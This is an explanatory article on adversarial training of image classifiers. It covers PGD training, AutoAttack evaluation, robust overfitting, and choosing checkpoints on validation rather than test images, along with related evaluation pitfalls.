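# Early-stopped PGD adversarial training as a baseline for claimed robustness gains

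## What is adversarial training, and how are its gains measured?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network, usually an image classifier, to keep giving the same answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. The network learns from images altered by an attack instead of from the originals. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that became the standard baseline, and over the next three years a series of papers reported improvements on it. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) then reported that the 2017 method could match virtually all of those improvements if training stopped earlier.

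### Adversarial examples and the training objective

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested GoogLeNet, a network that classifies pictures from the large ImageNet collection, by shifting each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the result, in which GoogLeNet's label for the photograph changes from "panda" to "gibbon".

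The attack works because it moves every pixel value in the direction that increases the network's error. Random noise of the same size would do very little, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model: if *n* inputs each move by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average size *m*, the output shifts by ε·*m*·*n*. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the small shifts add up.

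Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,h(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad h(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label. The pair (*x*, *y*) comes from 𝒟, the distribution of images that the network should handle, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. The perturbation δ is an array that the attacker adds to the image and that has the same shape, and 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations. *L* is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The inner part, *h*, is the loss on an image after the most harmful allowed perturbation, and the outer part is a search for the weights that keep the average of *h* low. Since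 𝒟 itself is not available, in practice one sums over the images in a training set.

𝒮 usually lets each pixel value change independently by at most ε, the perturbation radius (a bound on the ℓ∞ norm). For small colour images, ε is nearly always 8/255, or 8 units on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for brightness.

Training then alternates between the two parts. An attack alters a batch of images, and the optimizer updates the weights on the altered images as it would in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds for a real network, but in their experiments the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

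### One step of PGD

The attack inside plain PGD training is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random perturbation within the radius and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the magnitude. The step size α sets how far each value moves. Clipping, the "projection" step, then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge.

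Take a single pixel value of 120, a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The attack may move this value anywhere between 112 and 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125. The gradient is positive, so the first step takes it to 127. The gradient is still positive, and the second step would take it to 129, which is outside the range, so the projection sets it to 128. By the third step the other 3,071 values have moved too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in which case it drops to 126. It makes no difference whether the gradient was enormous or barely above zero. (An original value of 250 could rise only to 255, since the result must still be a valid image.)

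Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps, which together cover 14 of the range's 16 units. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so seven-step training does about eight times the gradient work of ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method, the attack used in the gibbon example, needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. But networks trained with it at large radii overfitted to the narrow set of images it produces and had no robustness against PGD.

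They trusted PGD because of an experiment in which they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### The data and the training run

Most of the claims at issue concern CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Training fits the network's weights to the training images, and the test images are used to estimate how well the finished network classifies new images. That estimate is reliable only if nobody uses the test set to make choices while developing the network. Those choices should be made on a validation set, a third group of images that the network does not train on. CIFAR-10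 does not include one, so researchers have to take it from the training images, as Rice and colleagues did when they held out 1,000.

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a training run lasts many epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point in the run. A single run can produce dozens of checkpoints, each a usable network with its own accuracy.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. It is separate from α, which controls how far pixels move. A high learning rate makes fast progress but keeps overshooting good settings, so training usually starts with a high rate and cuts it later, which is called learning-rate decay. The schedule that Rice and colleagues adopted from the 2017 work cuts the rate at epochs 100 and 150.

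Using performance under attack to decide when to stop training is an old idea in this field. In 2014, while training on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the error on clean validation images had levelled off but the error on attacked ones was still changing, so they used the latter to choose the number of epochs.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Improving robust accuracy tends to reduce clean accuracy. For example, the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training.

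Robust accuracy is reported under a named attack because the result depends on the attack. Ideally, one would count the images for which no allowed perturbation causes a mistake. But an attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

Published results for a single set of weights show this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released a PGD-trained network, the "Madry model" of later papers, in their *cifar10 challenge* and kept a leaderboard of attacks on it. Croce and Hein (2020) later ran their own ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, on the same model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The clean and AutoAttack figures below come from their paper, and the rest come from the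 leaderboard.

| Attack on the released network, radius 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.14% |
| PGD computed on a different network, then transferred | 63.39% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten random restarts | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (2018) | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% |

A paper that tested its network with the one-step attack and compared the result with the 47.04% would have shown an eight-point gain even if its network was no more robust.

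More PGD steps do not always strengthen the attack, and Croce and Hein give two reasons. First, the fixed step size can leave the attack stuck at a mediocre loss however long it runs. Second, when a network assigns almost all probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero. At ordinary numerical precision it can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. They demonstrated this second problem on a published CIFAR-10 network by dividing its output scores by a constant. PGD went from almost useless to effective, even though the network's decisions were unchanged because the highest score stayed highest.

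### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the person evaluating a defense has nothing to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps of 2ε to explore the allowed region. At set intervals, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. One version uses the cross-entropy loss, so its improvement over PGD comes from the better search.

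The other version also replaces the loss with one that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the network's raw scores for each class. The basic form divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so an overconfident network's large scores do not by themselves flatten the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that aims at nine wrong classes, one at a time, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

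The new loss seems to matter more than the new step rule. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy under the strongest standard PGD setting was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the ratio loss. Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by another one to two points.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and succeeds if that perturbation fits inside the radius. It uses gradients of the scores instead of the loss, which sometimes gets it past defenses that defeat PGD. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake, and stops after 5,000 queries. It can therefore be used to check networks whose gradients are uninformative but whose answers are still easy to change.

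On the released 2017 network, the two Auto-PGD versions reduced accuracy to 44.75% and 44.28%, FAB to 44.75% and Square Attack to 53.10%. The ensemble reduced it further, to 44.04%, because the attacks succeed on slightly different images. The ensemble gains little over its best member on a well-behaved network like this one, but it helps more on unusual networks. Croce and Hein found networks on which the cross-entropy version fell 89 points short of the best attack, while the ratio-loss version always came within 12 points.

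AutoAttack also gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and its designers offered it as a minimum test. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also records lower figures from other attacks. It lists one network at 72.08% under AutoAttack and at 68.94% under an attack adapted to that network's defense.

### The gains that papers claimed before 2020

Before AutoAttack appeared in 2020, papers mostly relied on PGD to measure robustness. They reported higher robust accuracy than the 2017 baseline and attributed the gain to their new techniques. Rice and colleagues list several of these techniques: momentum in the attack, matrix estimation, logit pairing (a change to the loss), and feature denoising (a change to the architecture).

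TRADES was the result to beat. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It changes the loss to also penalize differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. They reported 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031 (8/255, rounded down), against 47.04% for the PGD-trained network of 2017. Clean accuracy was lower, at 84.92% against 87.30%.

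The TRADES network was more robust than the older one, and a weak attack does not explain this gap. The TRADES network was still 56.43% accurate against PGD with 1,000 steps. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for it and 44.04% for the older network, so both dropped by about three points and the gap barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues credited the greater robustness to their loss and the theory behind it, and they did use the same architecture as the 2017 work. But their training attack took ten steps where the older one took seven, and the 47.04% in their comparison exactly matches the leaderboard entry for the released network. That suggests they reused that figure instead of training a plain PGD network under their own settings. If so, the gap of nine and a half points reflects all the differences between the two training runs, including the learning-rate schedule and the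 choice of checkpoint as well as the new loss.

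## What happens when adversarial training runs to the end?

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images tends to rise slowly for as long as training continues, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Many researchers save the best checkpoint as a precaution, but Rice and colleagues point out that it tends to come from the end of the run anyway. They found that in adversarial training, the network instead becomes most robust partway through the run and then loses much of that robustness.

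### The main run on CIFAR-10

Their main experiment repeated plain PGD training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The attack had a radius of 8/255 and took ten steps of 2/255. Training lasted 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Throughout the run, they measured robust accuracy on the test images under the same attack.

Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. This 8.2-point drop in the second half of the run is almost as large as the nine and a half points by which TRADES had beaten the released 2017 network.

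Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising while the network got worse at resisting attacks on images it hadn't trained on. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Clean accuracy was 86.1% at the best checkpoint and 86.6% at the end, so someone who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the run was going well.

The log of a smaller run, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) published in the code repository *robust overfitting*, shows the sequence epoch by epoch. The network was a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, and the learning rate dropped once, after 60 of the 110 epochs. The best checkpoint in the table is the one with the highest test accuracy under ten-step PGD.

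| Epoch | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust loss, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last before the cut) | 46.0% | 47.2% | 1.41 | 73.4% |
| 61 | 52.3% | 51.7% | 1.27 | 79.8% |
| 65 (best) | 56.3% | 52.6% | 1.25 | 81.1% |
| 85 | 60.7% | 50.7% | 1.33 | 82.1% |
| 110 (final) | 63.9% | 48.1% | 1.50 | 83.3% |

Until the learning rate was cut, the network did about as well on the test images as on the training images. One epoch at the lower rate improved both accuracies by several points. Test accuracy peaked four epochs later, and by the end of training the network's robust accuracy was almost 16 points higher on the training images than on the test images.

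The robust loss on test images ended higher than it had been before the cut, even though robust accuracy was still slightly better, so the network must have become more confident in its wrong predictions. When the run ended, it was still misclassifying more than a third of the attacked training images, so its robustness on new images had begun to fall without it having memorised the training set.

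### Other datasets and another kind of attacker

Rice and colleagues ran the same test on three more datasets: SVHN (photographed house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), and ImageNet. They also trained networks against an attacker whose perturbation has a limited ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. This attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

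The "best" figure below is the highest robust accuracy that any checkpoint reached on the test images under a PGD attack at the listed norm and radius. The "final" figure is the average robust accuracy over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
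| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

Robust accuracy fell between the best checkpoint and the end of training in all eight cases, though the smallest drop was only 1.2 points. The best figures are slightly too high because each is the highest of many measurements on the test images. That bias cannot explain drops of six or eight points, and on CIFAR-10 Rice and colleagues found a checkpoint with nearly the same robust accuracy when they used held-out images to choose it instead.

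On SVHN, the decline began before the learning rate dropped, starting after the ninth epoch in the ℓ2 run. Training on SVHN began at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut, and Rice and colleagues infer that this rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin. So the decline can begin without a sudden cut, although on the CIFAR datasets it followed one.

The two ImageNet results show the largest falls but deserve the least weight. Rice and colleagues started with networks that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) had released in *Robustness (Python Library)* and trained them further. The ℓ2 network had already trained for at least 110 epochs, and its robustness changed little until Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.001. For the ℓ∞ network, nobody could find the original logs, so the length and schedule of its earlier training are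 unknown.

The results were also noisy enough that Rice and colleagues averaged the plotted curves over ten-epoch windows. In the ℓ∞ run, robust accuracy started at 33.6%, reached 37.3% at one checkpoint and averaged 14.5% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The size of that fall is therefore uncertain. The ℓ2 network varied less at the end, averaging 5.2% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Both standard deviations measure variation within one run, and repeated runs might differ by more.

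Rice and colleagues also give inconsistent values for the ℓ2 radius on ImageNet: 76/255 in their tables, 128/255 in their main text and 3 in their appendix, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The correct value is almost certainly 3, since Engstrom and colleagues trained the released network at that radius and the results folder in *robust overfitting* is named "l2_eps_3".

The accuracies also fit only a radius of 3. Engstrom and colleagues measured 35.16% for the released network at radius 3 and 54.42% at radius 0.5 (almost exactly 128/255). A best checkpoint of 37.0% would be a small improvement on the first figure. If the radius had been 128/255, the network would have started 17 points above its supposed peak. The discrepancy does not undermine the finding that robustness collapsed, but comparing the 37.0% with another network's accuracy at 128/255 would involve attacks whose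 radii differ by a factor of six.

### Smoother learning-rate schedules

Since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 jumped and then fell right after a tenfold cut, the abruptness of the cut was an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 with the standard stepwise schedule and four smoother ones:

- **Multiple decay:** the rate starts at 0.1 and drops by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs.
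- **Linear decay:** the rate stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs, slides to 0.01 over the next 50 and remains there for the last 50.
- **Cosine:** the rate follows a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero over 200 epochs.
- **Cyclic:** the rate climbs from zero to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs, then returns to zero by epoch 200.

All four alternatives to the stepwise schedule smoothed the curve but didn't prevent overfitting, and none reached as high a peak. With most of them, the best checkpoint still came well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule's best checkpoint came near the end, but overfitting had kept it from improving further. Stretching this schedule to 300 epochs made both the best and final checkpoints worse.

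They then tried to tune the stepwise learning rate schedule, which had given the ResNet-18 a best robust accuracy of 53.3%. Making the first cut earlier, at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90, gave peaks between 52.6% and 53.1%. Starting at a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the peak to 49.0%. Changing the rate after the cut from the usual 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the peak to 50.7%, while changing it to 0.006 raised the peak to 54.0%. Robust overfitting followed in all of these runs.

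The gain from 53.3% to 54.0% is weak evidence that the lower learning rate is better, because Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoints on the test images and report no repeated runs. The losses of three or four points are less likely to be due to chance. A network's best robust accuracy therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on when training stops, so two methods can differ at their best checkpoints just because they were trained with different learning rates.

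### Wider networks

Larger networks and longer training both allow a closer fit to the training images. In ordinary training, neither usually does lasting harm to test accuracy. As a network grows, it may improve, then worsen, then improve again on test images, a pattern known as double descent. Researchers often cite the second improvement to explain why very large networks generalise well.

Rice and colleagues tested whether larger networks would also prevent robust overfitting. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the width factor, which multiplies the number of channels in the network's layers. They give the depth as 28 layers, but three of the training scripts in *robust overfitting* build wide networks with 34. The best checkpoints are again those with the highest robust accuracy on the test images under ten-step PGD.

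Wider networks were more robust at both the best and final checkpoints. Going from width factor 10 to 20, the largest the hardware could handle, raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final from 48.6% to 51.2%. The final checkpoints also showed double descent, with accuracy improving steadily beyond a width factor of 5. But the gap between best and final remained at every width, and was still 7.0 points at width factor 20.

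Wider networks are more robust, but training past the best checkpoint reduces robustness at every width. The widest network had 51.2% robust accuracy at the end of training, while the much smaller ResNet-18 reached 53.3% at its best checkpoint under the same attack. A gain of a few points credited to a new architecture or loss could therefore easily have come from a difference in stopping time.

### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

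Adversarial training can also fail more severely through catastrophic overfitting, which is easily confused with robust overfitting because the names are similar. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived training with the one-step fast gradient sign method. When the training attack started from a random perturbation and took a step of 10/255, the CIFAR-10 network reached 46.06% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. When the training attack started from the unmodified image, or took a step of 16/255, robust accuracy was 0.00%.

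In what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs but still resists the one-step attack it trains on. They suggest that this happens partly because the training attacks lack variety. A single step from the unmodified image usually moves each pixel value by the full radius, so the network never learns to handle the smaller changes that PGD can find.

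This failure is easy to catch because it shows up on the training images. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one small batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, the two setups that had failed reached 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under the stronger PGD test.

The same check would miss robust overfitting, in which the network is trained and tested against the same attack and its accuracy under that attack keeps improving on the training images. The decline appears only on images outside the training set. Both remedies are called early stopping, although the earlier one requires testing with a stronger attack and this one requires testing on images held out from training.

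One-step training can lead to both catastrophic and robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran it for 200 epochs with the stepwise schedule, the recommended step of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A smaller step of 7/255 prevented that, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% at the checkpoint that scored best on the test images to 40.2% at the end.

A shorter training run could avoid the decline in robustness without choosing a checkpoint. With a cyclic learning rate and only 50 epochs, one-step training finished at 46.8%, about level with the best checkpoint of the long run. The number of epochs had to be right, since shorter runs ended before the network had learned enough and longer ones overfitted. A short schedule can therefore have the same effect as early stopping, even when a paper never mentions early stopping.

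## How is a checkpoint chosen by robust validation accuracy?

A short schedule requires knowing in advance how many epochs to run. The alternative is to measure robustness on held-out images throughout training and use the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues recommend this method and tested it on a small network. For their best-known result, the comparison with TRADES, they used a looser version in which they chose the checkpoint using the test images.

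### The procedure

On CIFAR-10 the steps are:

1. Before training, set aside a validation set, such as the 1,000 images that Rice and colleagues held out, and leave the test images alone.
2. Train for one epoch on PGD-perturbed images.
3. Attack the validation images with PGD and record the share that the network still classifies correctly. Rice and colleagues used the same ten-step attack as in training.
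4. If this share is the highest so far, save the weights in place of the previously saved ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the schedule ends.
6. Load the saved checkpoint, attack the test images once with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, and report the result together with clean accuracy.

The attack in step 3 has to generate new perturbations from scratch after every epoch, because those that caused misclassifications with the previous weights may not do so with the new ones.

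The validation metric also has to measure performance under attack. In the 110-epoch ResNet-18 log from the previous section, choosing by clean accuracy would have selected the last epoch, which was the least robust since the learning-rate cut. Robust loss would have been a reasonable alternative to robust accuracy, because both select the same checkpoint.

### Stopping the run, or finishing it and going back

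The steps above finish the training run and then select an earlier checkpoint, even though the method is called "early stopping". Halting the run early would save a lot of computation. If the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run comes just after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, almost half of the epochs contribute nothing to the result.

A common rule for deciding when to stop training, called patience, ends the run once the validation measure has gone a set number of epochs without improving. This rule works poorly with a stepwise learning rate schedule. In the same ResNet-18 log, robust test accuracy reached 47.1% at epoch 35 and did not exceed that until epoch 60, the last epoch before the learning rate cut. A patience of 20 epochs would have ended the run at epoch 55 and kept a checkpoint with 47.1% robust accuracy. Ten more epochs would have produced one with 52.6%. Starting the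 count only after the cut would avoid this particular mistake.

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in ordinary training, on small tabular datasets and two image collections, one of them CIFAR-10. When every run was trained to the end, choosing a checkpoint by its validation score on the target metric, such as accuracy, often came at least as close to the best test result as choosing by validation loss. Accuracy-type metrics could do worse when they were also used to decide when to stop training. The paper did not study adversarial training, but judging by the ResNet-18 log, the risk appears to be at least as large there, because so much of the improvement comes in one jump.

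### What the extra measurements cost

Compute is easiest to count in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the network's output for an image, and a backward pass computes gradients. In Rice and colleagues' *robust overfitting* code, each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and one more forward pass measures the loss at the end of the attack. Training then takes a forward and a backward pass to update the weights, plus a forward pass on the clean image for the log. With ten attack steps, each training image needs 13 forward and 11 backward passes. Each validation image needs 13 forward and 10 backward passes, because validation doesn't update the weights.

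An epoch on 49,000 training images takes about 1.18 million passes, and attacking 1,000 validation images adds 23,000, or 2%. The logged times are consistent with this count. An epoch of ResNet-18 training took about 277 seconds, and attacking all 10,000 test images took about 52 seconds, so attacking 1,000 images should take about five seconds. Over 200 epochs, validation adds roughly 17 minutes to more than 15 hours of training. Holding out the validation images also reduces the training data by 2%.

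Using AutoAttack in step 3 would take far more compute. Suppose the model still classified half of the 1,000 validation images correctly after the first three attacks. Square Attack, the fourth and last, could then use up to 5,000 forward passes on each of those images, or 2.5 million in total, which is about twice as many passes as the training epoch. People therefore usually select checkpoints with a faster attack and run the slower one only at the end.

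### The validation experiment and the comparison with TRADES

Rice and colleagues tested validation-based selection on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18. The checkpoint selected using 1,000 held-out images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Both had 81.8% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy on the validation images closely followed robust accuracy on the test set throughout training, so the decline was visible without using the test set.

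They concluded that choosing the checkpoint on the test set hardly inflates the result. The experiment supports this only weakly, because they report one validation-chosen checkpoint and no repeated runs, and the 0.2-point gap amounts to only 20 test images.

**The headline comparison with TRADES did not use a validation set.** For plain PGD training, Rice and colleagues chose the wide residual network's checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test images, then reported its accuracy on those same images. They did the same when they reran TRADES. They acknowledge that this leaks test information and urge other researchers to use validation sets. But the published logs include a validation run only for the ResNet-18, so they give no figure for a wide network checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy. The released weights for the wide network also come from the "best" checkpoint, which the code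 selects by test accuracy even when a validation set is available.

### How precise is a score on 1,000 images?

Robust accuracy on a finite set of images is an estimate, and it would come out slightly different on another random set. If the true accuracy is *p* and the set has *n* images, the standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

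For *p* = 0.53, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. Using ten times as many images reduces the error only by a factor of about three.

A set of 1,000 images is large enough to detect robust overfitting. When two checkpoints are measured on separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.2 points. The wide network's fall of 8.2 points is almost four times as large. In practice the comparison is more precise, because both checkpoints are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard or easy sample affects both scores. The decline also lasts for dozens of epochs, so one unlucky measurement could not produce it.

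In the ResNet-18 log, robust test accuracy stayed between 51.6% and 52.6% for twelve epochs after the cut. A validation set of 1,000 images is too small to identify reliably which of those twelve checkpoints is best. But each is within about a point of the best, so the procedure works as long as it selects one of them and not a later checkpoint, when robust accuracy has fallen. The same 1,000 images would be too few to decide between two training methods half a point apart.

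Choosing the maximum also biases the score upward. Each measured accuracy includes some error, and the highest of many measurements is likely to have a positive error. If twelve checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be 1.6 standard errors too high, which is 2.6 points on 1,000 images or 0.8 on 10,000. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints classify mostly the same images correctly, so their errors are correlated. The twelve epochs in the log averaged 52.1% and the best scored 52.6%, so reporting the best adds about half a point, part of which may be a real difference between the checkpoints.

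When the checkpoint is chosen on a separate validation set, this bias affects only the validation score, which doesn't need to be reported. The test images were not used to choose the checkpoint, so the test score is a fair estimate of its robust accuracy. If the checkpoint is chosen on the test set instead, the published score is inflated. An inflation of half a percentage point could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched methods, especially if only one of them used test-set selection.

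### Do papers select on validation or test images?

Nobody appears to have counted how many robustness papers use each procedure. Some recent ones use the stricter one. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes early stopping on PGD-attacked validation images, followed by a final evaluation with AutoAttack and the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD.

In neighbouring fields, test-set selection remains common enough for people to complain about it. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) is about training on images with wrong labels, where networks also get worse if they train for too long. According to that paper, most studies report either the best test accuracy of the run or the average over the last few epochs. It adds a third figure, the test accuracy at the epoch that a validation set picks. (The average over the last epochs does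 at least avoid the upward bias, because nobody chooses those epochs for their scores.)

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect computer intrusions, found that four published systems had code that chose checkpoints using test labels. Others used fixed rules or rules based on training or validation data, and the audit makes no claim about how widespread the problem is. The auditors also compared selection rules on a fixed set of trained models. Graph neural networks had a large advantage over linear models when the auditors chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The averages were much closer when they used the test set to choose the checkpoint, or used every model's final checkpoint.

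The validation rule wasn't necessarily the fairest of the three. The validation data contained only harmless activity, and for six of the ten linear models the rule picked the first checkpoint evaluated. Choosing a robust network by its clean accuracy would be a similar mistake. Held-out data prevent leakage from the test set, but they help choose a checkpoint only if what is measured on them resembles the measurement that matters.

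*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measures the bias from choosing a checkpoint on test data, using a text classifier that flags harmful prompts. It compares the checkpoint chosen on validation data with the best checkpoint on the test set. The gap in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.019 on one of six tasks and at most about 0.008 on the others. This is in line with the 0.2 points that Rice and colleagues found, though a text classifier under no attack is weak evidence about adversarial training.

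### When the selection attack is too weak

The attack in step 3 poses a larger danger, because the gap between robust accuracy under PGD and true robust accuracy can change during training. If PGD starts to work badly against the network, measured robust accuracy rises and the procedure saves that checkpoint.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found this kind of failure. They trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES, chose checkpoints by ten-step PGD on validation images, and then tested them with AutoAttack. Runs with identical settings and different random seeds could end very differently. These are two such runs on CIFAR-100:

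| Measurement | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Robust accuracy, Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD than the other network, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, defeated it far more often than PGD did. This is the usual sign of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them.

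Li and colleagues trace the problem to the TRADES loss. The attack inside TRADES pushes the predictions for the clean and perturbed images apart, and training pulls them back together. A network can keep the predictions close by becoming robust, or by making its loss surface so rugged that it is hard for a gradient attack to push them apart. Plain PGD training instead compares each prediction with the correct label, which Li and colleagues suggest makes it less prone to the problem.

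The failure depends heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, with a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable when the TRADES penalty had a weight of 1, seven of ten were at a weight of 3, and none were at 6. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at a weight of 1, and none were at 3 or 6. The best-known TRADES result used CIFAR-10 and a weight of 6, so these experiments give no reason to doubt it.

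Some unstable runs recovered on their own later in training. In such a run, the selected checkpoint may come from the period of gradient masking even though the run contains good ones. The final AutoAttack test would expose this problem but not fix it, because choosing another checkpoint by its AutoAttack score on the test images would turn them into a validation set.

Li and colleagues therefore add a second condition to step 4. After each PGD attack, they use the gradient at the attack's end point to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the allowed radius. The estimate is close to zero if the attack has converged and large if it got stuck. Their algorithm saves a checkpoint only if its PGD accuracy is the highest so far and the estimate is below a threshold. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the algorithm also adds random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch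 to push the network out of the masked state. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs. The check needs little extra computation because the validation attack already computes most of what it uses.

### Stopping the attack early is something else

"Early-stopped PGD" has a second meaning in the literature. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind TRADES, use it for a method that shortens the attack on each training image without changing the number of epochs. They call the whole method friendly adversarial training.

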